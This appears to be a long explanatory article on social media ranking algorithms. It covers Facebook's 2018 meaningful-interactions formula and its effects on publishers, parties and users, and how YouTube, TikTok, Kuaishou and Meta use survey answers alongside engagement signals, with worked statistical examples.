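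In 2019, Facebook's researchers found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and low-quality news. Employees proposed giving different reactions different weights that year, but the company kept the weights equal. As one of them later put it, "the voice of caution won out". Some employees were reluctant to rank emotions, and one argued that posts that make people angry might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. That is a good reason not to suppress angry posts but a weaker reason to promote them, because a positive weight on anger assumes that angry people want more of what angered them.

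Further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, and in 2020 Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. The choice also involved public relations. According to a July 2020 document that Metz quotes, employees had asked the communications team whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

Removing anger from the formula did little about arguments in the comments. If the photograph's 20 reactions were all "love" and the complaint's 10 were all "angry", the new weights would reduce the photograph's total to 390 and the complaint's to 705. The complaint would then lead by 315 points, up from 305, provided the comment weights stayed the same.

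In the 2020 changes, Facebook stopped counting deleted comments and comments consisting of a single full stop. Each full stop had counted for 15 points, and people used them to push posts up the feed. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists other leaked documents on the metric, including a plan to filter out bullying and excessive comments. A bullying filter is a more direct remedy than a lower weight on anger because it depends on what people write to each other. It is also harder to build, and would presumably let through a heated but civil argument.

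In spring 2020, Facebook removed downstream MSI from the ranking of civic and health posts, after finding in tests that doing so reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending the change to other subjects. She told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

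By then, Facebook was using MSI to decide which changes to launch as well as to rank posts, which made the formula's mistakes harder to correct. A change that prevented a thousand angry comments would lower MSI as much as one that prevented a thousand friendly comments of the same length between equally close people. Unless Facebook used another measure to distinguish the two changes, it would record both as losses.

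In August 2021, Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering who oversaw the feed's ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

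## What did the Facebook change do to posts, publishers and users?

Facebook meant the 2018 formula to fill people's feeds with conversations between friends. Its data scientists came to believe that it was also damaging news and politics on the site. Hagey and Horwitz quote a memo in which one team described "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content, such as politics and news". The team based this on which posts spread and how publishers had responded. Facebook also tested the formula's effects on users and found very little change in how they felt.

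### Which posts spread

The data scientists mostly blamed reshares. "Misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares," researchers wrote. They concluded that giving reshared posts so much weight had made angry voices louder.

But reshares may also have been worse than other posts before 2018, so their poor quality doesn't show how much the formula changed. It does suggest that a formula rewarding reshares will promote more bad material than one that ignores them.

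Cunningham and colleagues list other internal findings. In 2019, a Facebook analyst found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scale. In 2020, Facebook found that users rated the posts with the very highest reach worse than average when asked whether posts were good or bad for the world. Zuckerberg had written in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

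Cunningham and colleagues point out that such correlations can mislead if they come only from posts that people saw. Suppose a feed shows any post that is either very engaging or very good. Every bad post in the feed must then be very engaging, but the good ones needn't be. Bad posts will therefore look more engaging than good ones, even if quality and engagement are unrelated among all the posts people write. The workshop participants knew about this problem and still thought there was often enough evidence of a real conflict between quality and engagement.

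Outsiders could see only how public posts performed. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change has spurred an angry … News Feed* (2019) describes a study of the first months of 2019 by NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media. Articles about abortion, religion and guns did well, and "angry" was the most common reaction to political posts. The most-shared story of the year so far was a 121-word item about a sex offender who might be near Waco, Texas. Its headline gave the location only as "in our area", so many people probably shared it because they mistakenly thought the man was near them.

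NewsWhip also found 50% more engagement than in 2018, but only about 10% more than in 2017. That means engagement in 2018 was about 27% below its 2017 level (1.1/1.5 ≈ 0.73), so most of the rise was a recovery from that drop. Nieman Lab adds that the divisive stories might have done well even if the algorithm hadn't promoted them.

### How publishers and parties responded

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain about what the formula rewarded. One of BuzzFeed's lists, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters criticised BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed struggled to get attention for its news videos and its articles on self-care and animals. Peretti wrote that junk science and disturbing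 news also did well, and that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

Peretti had a commercial reason to complain. BuzzFeed's traffic was 13% lower in the first half of 2018 than in the previous six months, according to Comscore figures cited by Hagey and Horwitz. Traffic fell 12% at ABC News, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site known for local forums. These losses help explain why publishers would seek comments, since a publisher that wanted its old traffic back now needed posts that people would respond to. They aren't evidence that feeds got worse, because Facebook had said it would show people less from publishers.

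Someone at Facebook looked into the problem that November in a memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?" Metz reports that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they drew more negative comments, and that the memo found the same problem at 13 other popular publishers and websites. This doesn't prove that the comments brought in the clicks, since a big scandal attracts both. But a publisher whose most-clicked stories also draw the angriest comments still has a reason to produce more stories like them.

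Political parties made similar complaints. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that parties in several European countries said engagement with positive posts and policy posts had fallen dramatically, so they had started posting far more negative material. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents harshly, but "you use what works". The researchers heard much the same from parties in Taiwan and India.

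Outside data only partly support the parties that blame Facebook for their negative campaigns, and those parties have an interest in blaming it. A Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes (2021) describes an analysis of Polish parties' posts. Before 2018, a mix of positive and negative posts did well, but afterwards negative posts were more likely to get many shares. However, Civic Platform, the main opposition party, seems to have turned more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018.

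Dominik Batorski, who founded the analytics firm Sotrender and studied the parties' pages, warned that much of the parties' online fighting happens on pages with no official link to them. Law and Justice's friendlier main page is therefore weak evidence that its supporters' campaigning became friendlier. The rewards for negative posts seem to have grown in Poland, but the official pages didn't all respond the same way.

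The Spanish figures are harder to interpret. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% over 15 months. But that period began after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, a few months before Facebook introduced the formula, and the dispute could explain much of the increase.

### What the tests on users found

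The MSI formula worked at first by Facebook's usual business measures. Tests in August 2018 found that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But staff had already found in April that it was reducing daily use on Android phones in India. By the end of September, they had identified 11 countries where Facebook was combining MSI with more video. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits.

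Surveys of how people felt gave less clear results. Most of these come from Cunningham and colleagues, and the summer surveys from Hagey and Horwitz:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Holdout test, 2018 | 0.5% more people reported the highest level of satisfaction |
| Survey of 100,000 people with a six-month holdout group, 2018 | No difference in general well-being |
| Repeated surveys, summer 2018 | Many users felt that their feeds had got worse |
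| Large-sample measures of satisfaction and relevance, reported in 2019 | No significant effect, or a barely significant one |

Cunningham and colleagues write that the "number of people" reporting the highest satisfaction rose by 0.5%, which suggests a relative increase. If 20% of people had reported it under the old formula, that increase would bring the share to 20.1%, or one more person in every thousand. A rise of half a percentage point would instead bring it to 20.5%, or five more in every thousand.

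There is some reason to doubt that reading, because it would require a very large sample. By the rule of thumb used earlier, reliably detecting one extra person in a thousand would take about 2.6 million answers in each group, while detecting five extra would take about 100,000. The percentage-point reading is therefore more plausible than the wording suggests. On either reading, the great majority of people were no more likely to choose the top answer than before.

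One of the measures reported in 2019 was whether the feed showed users the people who were important to them, which was close to the purpose of the change. Even with large samples, Facebook could barely detect a difference on this measure, if there was one.

The well-being survey found no detectable effect, though it was large enough to pick up a small one. If half of the 100,000 people were in the holdout group, it could reliably detect a shift of about 0.018 standard deviations. If only a tenth were, it could detect about 0.03. Zuckerberg had said the change would improve people's well-being, but any average improvement over those six months was probably too small for the survey to detect reliably. Any average harm was probably that small too, which is evidence against the view that the formula made Facebook's users miserable.

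The survey could still have missed serious harm to a few users. If the formula had lowered the well-being of 2% of users by half a standard deviation and left everyone else's unchanged, the average would have fallen by only 0.01 standard deviations, too little for the survey to detect reliably.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal may explain why the summer surveys seem to contradict the holdout test. In March 2018, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. According to *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a monopoly ruling by the US District Court for the District of Columbia, the scandal caused the largest fall in user sentiment in the company's history. People who had lost trust in Facebook might also have rated their feeds lower. Such news affects a survey of all users much more than a comparison with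 a holdout group, because both groups hear it.

### Changes that reach both groups

Holdout tests miss changes in what publishers and parties post, and these changes can be large. Suppose half of parties' posts were attacks, and the old formula showed attacks and other posts equally often. The new formula shows each attack to twice as many people. The parties notice and increase attacks to 80% of their posts, the share the Polish team estimated for its own negative posts.

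Of every 100 party posts, 80 are now attacks. People in the holdout group still have the old formula, so attacks make up 80% of the party posts they see. For everyone else, each attack counts twice, so the share is 160 out of 180, or 89%. The test therefore measures a difference of 9 percentage points, although the share of attacks in most people's feeds has risen by 39 points, from 50% to 89%.

This could also explain why people said their feeds had got worse even though the holdout test found a slight improvement. The posts may have got worse for everyone, while the new formula chose among them slightly better than the old one did. If the formula also encouraged people to write more to their friends, the test would have missed part of that benefit, because friends in the holdout group would have benefited too.

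Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* makes the same point about academic experiments from 2020, arguing that small effects on individual users are consistent with large effects overall. But its author, Tom Cunningham, sees other reasons to doubt that social media has contributed substantially to polarization. The holdout tests do not rule out a large effect through publishers and parties, but they are not evidence of one.

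Facebook mainly defended itself against the broader accusation that it had divided society. Its memo to staff from autumn 2021, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, argued that polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media existed, and that polarization had fallen in some countries where people use social media heavily. It also pointed out that false and polarizing posts circulate on messaging apps that have no ranking. It said the 2018 change was meant to show people more from their friends, family and groups, but conceded that people were now more likely to see posts by "a rogue uncle or an old school classmate" with extreme views.

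These are good reasons to reject the idea that one formula caused America's divisions. But they don't refute the narrower claim by Peretti, the parties and Facebook's data scientists that the formula gave publishers and politicians a reason to post divisive material. That claim could be true despite the polarization of the 1990s, and Facebook could sincerely want to bring friends together and still reward a party for attacking its opponents.

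### Taking comments and shares out of political ranking

In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which are reshared posts shown to people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. The limit would reduce the reach of a rumour that had passed through four strangers, but not that of a mutual friend's baby photo reshared by a cousin, because the person seeing the photo knows its author.

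Facebook removed the downstream MSI boost from civic and health posts in spring 2020, when it was already making similar changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. The tests behind the decision are better evidence against the formula than the internal correlations are. When Facebook reduced one term in the ranking, false posts spread less. This suggests that the term caused part of the problem, though it doesn't show how much.

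In 2021, Facebook went further with political posts and removed all the weight on predicted comments and shares. In the earlier example, the complaint about a cycle lane scored 2.40 for the frequent commenter at the launch weights, and 2.10 of that came from comments. Without the weight on comments, it would score 0.30, far below the graduation photograph's 1.80.

The change stops rewarding people for starting political arguments, but it also stops rewarding them for starting useful discussions. A neighbour's polite question about the same cycle lane would lose its comments too. Facebook also has to decide which posts count as political, and a post about a school closure or petrol prices could be classed as political or not.

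Asking people about posts is a more precise remedy. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by how it predicted users would answer a survey about whether a post was worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In 2022, it tested a model that predicted dislike from small signals, such as pressing the X in the corner of a post. The number of posts that people called worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. Both results came from changing what users saw, and the benefit could eventually be larger if producers noticed that inflammatory posts no longer helped them.

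Producers don't always notice such changes, however. Confederation, a far-right Polish party that does well on Facebook, said in 2021 that it hadn't felt much effect from Facebook's decision to stop counting angry reactions. That isn't surprising, since its posts could still gain reach from comments. One video it posted, of people trying to pull down a barbed-wire fence, had drawn more than 1,000 comments.

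Some employees were wary of judging political parties. After a study found that extreme parties drew more anger and love than others, one employee wrote that every party in it was legal and that Facebook shouldn't treat some as less worthy of an audience. A colleague agreed about the parties but thought Facebook should still ask which kinds of messages its formula amplified. The colleague was right to treat that as a separate question. Facebook had already chosen to amplify some messages by giving a long comment thirty times the weight of a like, so leaving the weights alone wasn't neutral either.

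### From friends' posts to recommended video

Facebook later shifted away from friends' posts, and this became an issue in the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The FTC argued that the two apps belonged to a separate market for keeping up with friends and family. Meta replied that people now use them mostly to watch videos by strangers. In November 2025, the District Court agreed with Meta, citing internal figures on how Americans spend their time.

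By January 2025, Americans were spending 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends. Fewer than 15% of the posts in Facebook's main feed were original posts by friends. Another internal count put this at 25%, possibly because it included posts that friends had reshared. In two years, the share of Facebook time spent on friends' content had fallen by almost a quarter, while the share spent on Reels, the short videos Meta introduced to compete with TikTok, had more than doubled.

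The court concluded that this was largely because people post less. They had moved to group chats, and a Meta presentation called it "almost impossible" to show users more posts from friends when friends were writing so few. The 2018 formula was partly an attempt to reverse this decline, but any effect it had on posting didn't last.

Long-time users also had friend lists full of people they no longer knew. In May 2018, a Facebook employee suggested that ranking encouraged this, according to a presentation published by Cameron and colleagues. The employee argued that because the feed hides dull posts, adding a friend has almost no downside, so it comes to mean "I might conceivably care about something you share someday". Other employees disagreed in the comments.

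Users still told Meta in surveys that they wanted more posts from friends, but the court gave more weight to their behaviour. Facebook had shown some users 20% more content from friends and others 20% less, and the time they spent hardly changed in either group. In an Instagram experiment, people who had Reels spent 48% more time on the app than a control group without it.

The 20% test doesn't show that people are indifferent to their friends' posts. If Facebook already puts the most interesting ones at the top, a 20% cut may remove mostly the dullest, such as an old classmate's holiday photos, and a 20% increase may add more like them. Someone could be indifferent to those photos and still value news of a sister's new baby.

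Time spent was reasonable evidence of what Meta competes with, which the court had to decide, but it is weaker evidence of what people value. In 2018, Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook and get more from it. By his own reasoning, then, a rise in time spent couldn't show that Reels had made the time more valuable.

Comments and shares have a different weakness, because their value as evidence depends on who wrote the post. Hagey and Horwitz report that after the 2018 change, content shared by close connections was more trustworthy than content from distant acquaintances, and users found it more meaningful. Someone who posts about a new baby is usually not trying to get as many comments as possible, so the comments are a fair sign of how much friends care. Publishers and political parties watch their numbers and adjust what they post, so their comment counts increasingly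 reflect how well they provoke replies. Facebook partly accounted for this difference by giving interactions between strangers less weight, but even with a multiplier of 0.3, a stranger's long, angry comment counted as much as nine likes.

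## Do survey answers predict more than clicks and minutes do?

YouTube and Facebook both came to rank by a mixture of predicted survey answers and predicted behaviour. A survey answer is usually closer to what someone values than a click is, but *Choosing the Right Weights* gives a mathematical reason for using both. The paper judges a signal by how well it tracks what the user values, how hard it is for producers to manipulate, and how much random error the system's predictions of it contain.

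### Accuracy and noise

The paper models one user and two items, one of which the user would value more on reflection. If the items are videos, the recommender ranks them by the usual weighted sum of predictions, and the user is better off when the more valuable video comes first.

A behaviour tracks value if people do it more often with the more valuable video. Call the difference in rates d. The predictions also contain random error, because a model trained on a different sample of data would have given somewhat different estimates. Call the standard deviation of that error σ. If the errors are independent, the best weight for each behaviour is proportional to:

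w = d / σ²

Suppose 80% of viewers would be satisfied with the better video and 40% with the worse one, so the difference, d, is 0.40 for surveys. Few people answer surveys, so the predictions are rough, and their error, σ, is also 0.40. Suppose also that 30% of viewers would click the better video and 20% the worse one, which has a flashy thumbnail that partly offsets its faults. For clicks, d is then 0.10, and σ is only 0.10 because clicks are plentiful. The best weights, d/σ², are 0.40/0.16 = 2.5 for the survey and 0.10/0.01 = 10 for the click.

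The chance of putting the better video first is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below Σwd / √(2Σw²σ²), which gives these results:

| Ranking rule | Chance that the better video comes first |
|---|---|
| Survey prediction alone | 76% |
| Click prediction alone | 76% |
| Both, with four times the weight on the survey | 77% |
| Both, with four times the weight on the click | 84% |

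The survey's gap is four times as large as the click's, but so is its error, so each predicts equally well alone. Together they predict better because their errors differ. Giving the survey more weight because it tracks value better loses most of this benefit, since the survey's errors then outweigh the information from clicks.

But d is an average, and some pairs of videos will differ from it. If a thumbnail is so misleading that the worse video gets the 30% click rate and the better one the 20%, the best weights give both videos the same expected total, and the system is equally likely to rank either first. More data would make this worse, because as σ for clicks approached zero, the formula would give clicks nearly all the weight and the system would get almost every such pair wrong. In the paper's simulations with many items, the formula's weights were also no longer the best when valued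 items differed in how strongly they attracted each behaviour.

In the model, both producers can put effort into attracting clicks without improving their videos. Because manipulation is equally hard for both, they do the same amount of it and their efforts cancel out. The user sees the better video first as often as they would without manipulation, and the only loss is the producers' wasted effort. This result assumes that a video's value is fixed and that manipulation is equally hard for everyone. But the political parties that told Facebook they had turned negative were changing what they posted, and a site that specialises in misleading headlines can probably write them more easily than a newsroom can. Surveys are harder to exploit than comments because the platform decides who receives them, though an uploader can still beg viewers for five stars.

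The paper tests its formula on about 70 million web links shared on Facebook, using likes and the five emoji reactions. It assumes that people who press "love" value the link, and it scores the other reactions by how closely they correlate with "love". It then ranks the popular links from each month of 2017, using weights calculated from the month before. Weights that allowed for noise produced more total value than both weights that ignored it and Facebook's own weights at the time. The weights that allowed for noise also selected less misinformation and more links to high-quality sites.

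This was a calculation on past data, so nobody saw the new rankings. The result for value is only as reliable as the assumption about "love". The result for misinformation is more persuasive because it is based on fact-checkers' ratings, which were not used to set the weights.

A platform could use survey answers in place of "love" to work out how well its other signals indicate what people value. If people like 20% of the videos they say they value and 5% of the rest, d is 0.15 for likes. Twenty thousand answers, half of them about valued videos, would measure that gap to within about one percentage point, but would be far too few to learn each person's tastes.

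### Fewer than one answer per ten thousand views

Kuaishou shows a satisfaction question on about 0.5% of video views, and people click on fewer than 2% of those questions, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). That is fewer than 100 answers per million views. Kuaishou could ask more often, but that would interrupt more people.

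Platforms therefore rely on predicted answers, which can be quite inaccurate for individuals. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, one platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. A correlation of that size means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers.

That is weak, but it can still be useful. If one video's prediction is a standard deviation above average and another's is a standard deviation below, and predictions and answers both follow bell curves, the person will prefer the first video about 61% of the time. A recommender makes hundreds of such choices for each user, so a small advantage on each can add up. But the advantage may vary. Several platforms said that a single model's accuracy differed between subjects, such as cats and politics, and between users.

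The wording of the question also affects the answers. Workshop participants often got significantly different results when they asked whether a post made the user angry than when they asked whether it would make other people angry. Several found it hard to get anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low bar, so it doesn't separate videos people quite liked from ones they loved. One YouTube survey dealt with this by offering "not good" and then four grades of praise, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

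A company that can choose the wording of a survey question has some control over the result. Several platforms tried different questions until they found ones whose answers matched their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation. If a company discards the questions that give other results, the answers to the remaining questions are poor evidence that users independently agree with its judgments, though they may still be a good way to find misinformation.

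### Correcting for people who don't answer

People who answer surveys differ from people who ignore them. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe how TikTok corrects for this when it asks viewers whether they liked a video or found it inappropriate. The method, inverse propensity weighting, gives more weight to answers from people who were less likely to respond.

Suppose a platform surveys 10,000 people, most of whom use it casually:

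| | Keen viewers | Casual viewers |
|---|---|---|
| People who see the survey | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Share who are satisfied | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of answering | 10% | 1% |
| Answers received | 100 | 90 |
| Satisfied answers | 90 | 45 |
| Weight on each answer | 10 | 100 |

In total, 5,400 of the 10,000 people are satisfied, or 54%. But 135 of the 190 answers are favourable, or 71%, because keen viewers give more than half the answers despite making up a tenth of the audience. The corrected rate is:

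corrected rate = Σ(yᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ(1/pᵢ)

Here y is 1 for a satisfied answer and 0 for any other, and p is that person's chance of answering. The formula gives (90 × 10 + 45 × 100) / (100 × 10 + 90 × 100), or 5,400/10,000, which matches the true 54%.

The platform doesn't know how likely each person is to answer a survey, so it trains a second model to predict this. At TikTok, one of the most useful inputs to that model is how many surveys the person has answered before.

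The correction works only if people who answer the survey resemble non-respondents with the same predicted chance of answering. Suppose that satisfied casual viewers answer 1.5% of the time and dissatisfied ones 0.5%. The average is still 1%, but three quarters of their answers are now favourable, and the corrected rate comes out at about 77% instead of 54%. Very small chances also make the estimates unstable. Someone with a 0.01% chance of answering would count as 10,000 people, so one mistaken tap could noticeably change the result. *SAQRec* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) limits this by setting a minimum value for p, which makes the estimates steadier but leaves some of the bias.

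At TikTok, the correction made predictions more accurate. Yu and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For predicting who would say they disliked a video, AUC rose from 0.742 to 0.766 overall, and from 0.71 to 0.855 among the quarter of respondents least likely to answer. Like YouTube's check of its own survey model, this test left out people who never answer surveys. The correction also improved the ranking of the predictions more than their average, which went from about 6% too high to 5% too low.

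In live tests, the share of survey answers calling a video sexually suggestive fell by 1.44%. The fall was 3.9% after reweighting, which suggests that the change helped infrequent respondents more than regular ones.

SAQRec, built by researchers at Renmin University and Kuaishou, makes the same kind of correction. Its data cover a week in 2023 on a short-video platform and contain 44,172 satisfied answers and 17,854 dissatisfied ones, so 29% were dissatisfied. A "click" in these data means watching for longer than a set time, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that people often watch that long without being satisfied.

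To test SAQRec, the researchers hid each user's latest click among 99 random videos the user hadn't watched. SAQRec ranked the hidden video first 36.4% of the time, compared with 35.2% without the correction and 32.1% for the best model that used no survey answers. Survey answers therefore contain information about future clicks that past clicks don't. But SAQRec is meant to find the clicks that people regret, so it should also be tested in a way that doesn't count every click as a success.

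Yu and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting can't fix random answers. If a fifth of respondents tap yes or no at random, true satisfaction rates of 80% and 40% appear as 74% and 42%. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 40 points to 32. Reweighting could increase the error if people who rarely answer are more likely to press anything to get rid of the question, because it gives each of their answers more weight.

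### Meta's True Interest survey

In January 2026, Meta described a survey-based system for Facebook's short videos. Each day, it picks some viewing sessions at random and asks people, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta reweights the answers, turns each into a yes or no, and uses them to train a small model called the User True Interest Survey model.

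Meta compared the model with the rule of thumb it had used before to identify people's interests:

| | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of real matches that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy: share of all videos that it judged correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |

The three percentages in either column imply that about 39% of the videos were real matches. Out of 1,000 videos, the old rule would predict about 370 matches, of which about 180 would be correct, while the model would predict about 410, of which about 260 would be correct. A rule that never predicted a match would be right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule's 59.5%. The old rule was easy to beat, so much of the improvement reflects how little Meta had known about people's interests.

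The survey model also takes the main ranking model's predictions of actions such as likes and shares as its inputs, so the comparison doesn't test surveys against clicks and minutes. It learns which combinations of behaviour go with a good match in the survey. Someone might watch celebrity gossip to the end without caring about it but share every video about restoring old tractors, and the model would learn from the survey answers to treat finishing a video and sharing one differently. Much of the evidence still comes from engagement, but the model uses it to predict survey answers, which are a better target.

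Meta tested the system on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Posts that broke Facebook's rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also reports that retention improved, but gives no figure. The score is one input to the ranking formula, where it modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one. Meta also uses it earlier, to find candidate videos that suit a person's interests. It says the changes have brought people more niche videos and fewer that are merely popular.

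Some rise in ratings is expected, because the model was trained on the same question. That training doesn't explain the rise in engagement as easily. A demanding test would train an identical extra layer on some behaviour, such as watching a second video by the same person, and measure how much of the 5.2% remained. This would separate the benefit of asking people from the benefit of adding another model.

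### Kuaishou's separate pathway for survey data

A network that learns from ten thousand views for every survey answer will mostly learn from the views. Multiplying the weight on each answer by ten thousand would balance the two, but then a few mistaken answers could damage a model that worked well. Li and colleagues' system, EASQ, keeps learning from answers separate from learning from views.

It asks, "Are you satisfied with this video?", and people can answer that they are satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The system then uses a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which engineers often use to adjust large language models. One layer of the network multiplies its input x by a large table of numbers, W. EASQ adds a correction made from two much smaller tables, A and B:

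output = Wx + BAx

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If A is 8 by 1,000 and B is 1,000 by 8, the correction needs only 16,000, so a small amount of data is enough to train it.

The behaviour and survey predictions both use this layer's full output. But errors in predicting behaviour can change only W, and errors in predicting survey answers can change only A and B. Views therefore can't outweigh survey answers when A and B are trained, and the answers can't destabilise W. Above this layer, each task has its own expert networks, like those YouTube used.

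The main model's final scores still come from the behaviour side, so EASQ adds a step that brings them closer to the survey answers. It takes one video that someone found satisfying and one that they didn't, and trains the main model to favour the satisfying one by a wider margin than the survey network does. This adapts direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on pairs of responses that people have compared. The usual method measures the margin against a fixed older model, but EASQ uses the survey network, which keeps learning as new survey answers arrive.

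Li and colleagues tested EASQ for seven days on 5.1% of traffic, in two different settings on the platform:

| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| Dissatisfied answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

These gains are small, but the increase in watch time is about five times the 0.1% that Zhan and colleagues called typical for Kuaishou. People watched slightly more and were also slightly more satisfied, as in YouTube's experiments with a better model. Part of the gain may come from the extra experts, which make the network larger. But when the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, performance fell most without the LoRA correction.

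EASQ shows its survey question only after someone has watched a video for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. This ensures that people have seen enough to judge, but anyone who feels cheated by a video and leaves after three seconds never gets the question. Reweighting answers by 1/p can't make up for those missing opinions, because these viewers' chance of being surveyed, p, is zero. Kuaishou's behaviour data record the quick exits, so clicks and minutes still cover a kind of dissatisfaction that its survey misses.

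### Asking people whether they will come back

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three survey questions on a video feed run by Meta. They collected answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. One question asked whether the video was worth the viewer's time, and another asked how closely it matched their interests. The third, which the researchers call Retentive Relevance, asked how likely the viewer was to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". Each question appeared straight after a video, even if the viewer had skipped it.

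The researchers then tried to predict who would return the next day. Anyone who watched only a trivial number of videos that day didn't count as returning. The baseline model used 28 days of each person's past activity, what they had done that day, how they had reacted to the video, and facts about the person and the content. The researchers added the answer to one question at a time and measured how much the predictions improved:

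| Information used | Answers collected | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with no survey | none | 78.0% | 0.830 |
| Baseline and "worth your time" | 76,263 | 78.0% | 0.828 |
| Baseline and interest match | 58,872 | 78.2% | 0.838 |
| Baseline and likelihood of returning | 63,708 | 83.0% | 0.860 |

Asking people whether they would return cut the share of wrong predictions from 22% to 17%. The other two questions made no significant difference. So when Meta already knew how someone had behaved, a single answer about whether a video was worth their time did not detectably improve predictions of whether they would return the next day.

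For people with little recorded activity, the return question raised AUC from 0.630 to 0.700, a bigger gain than for users overall. Accuracy rose by 3 points for this group, compared with 5 points overall. A "very likely" answer raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, comment or share did. That makes sense, since Meta learns most from an answer when it has little other data about the person.

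Asking people whether they will return is close to asking for the outcome itself. Someone who opens the app on the train every morning can truthfully answer "very likely" even after a dull video. Bakhshi and colleagues include "posts like this" in the question to tie the answer to the video, and in interviews with eight people, nearly all could distinguish it from the other questions. But people who understand the question can still base their answers on their habits. One check would be to ask the same people about several videos and see how much their answers change.

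In the 14-day live test, ranking by the predicted answers did much less for retention than the 5-point gain suggests, as would be expected if most of the extra accuracy came from people's habits and plans. Meta trained a simple model to predict who would answer "likely" or "very likely". It boosted videos with a predicted probability above 0.76, demoted those below 0.38, and left the rest alone. The model was right about 80% of the videos it boosted but only 60% of those it demoted, so it pushed down many videos that people would have wanted more of.

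| Measure | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | 0.026 |
| Likes | +0.169% | 0.100 |
| Skips | −0.188% | 0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | 0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% | 1.3 |

An increase of 0.03% is three extra sessions for every 10,000, and the margin of error only just excludes zero. More impressively, fewer people reported content or asked to see less of it. These actions express an opinion about the videos themselves, whether or not the person plans to return the next day. The study supports using the return question to find videos people don't want at least as much as using it to bring people back.

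### How interest match could raise retention without predicting it

Meta reports that ranking by interest match improved retention on Facebook. In Bakhshi and colleagues' study, also from Meta, interest match did not significantly improve predictions of who would return. These results can both be true because the tests measure different things. A prediction test measures whether one opinion about one video helps to identify who will come back, while a live test changes many of the videos that people see and measures whether more of them come back.

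Suppose 80% of people return each day, and each well-matched video raises a person's chance of returning by 0.01 percentage points. A comparison of 29,000 people who call a video a good match with 29,000 who don't would have a standard error of about 0.33 points, far too large to detect that effect. Now suppose a new formula gives everyone 20 more well-matched videos a day, which raises the chance of returning by 0.2 points. A test with 5 million people in each group would easily detect this increase, because its standard error would be about 0.025 points.

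The baseline model could also hide some of the effect of a good match, because it already included what each person had done that day. Suppose a well-matched video leads someone to watch for another half hour, which makes them more likely to return. The baseline already includes that half hour, so the interest answer seems to add nothing, even though the match led to the extra viewing. The 28 days of past activity could hide some of the effect in the same way, since people who have been getting well-matched videos for a month have probably watched more of them.

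A restaurant has a similar choice of questions. Asking diners whether they will come back tomorrow predicts tomorrow's business better than asking whether they liked the soup, because it identifies the people who work across the road. But the answer about the soup is more useful to the kitchen.

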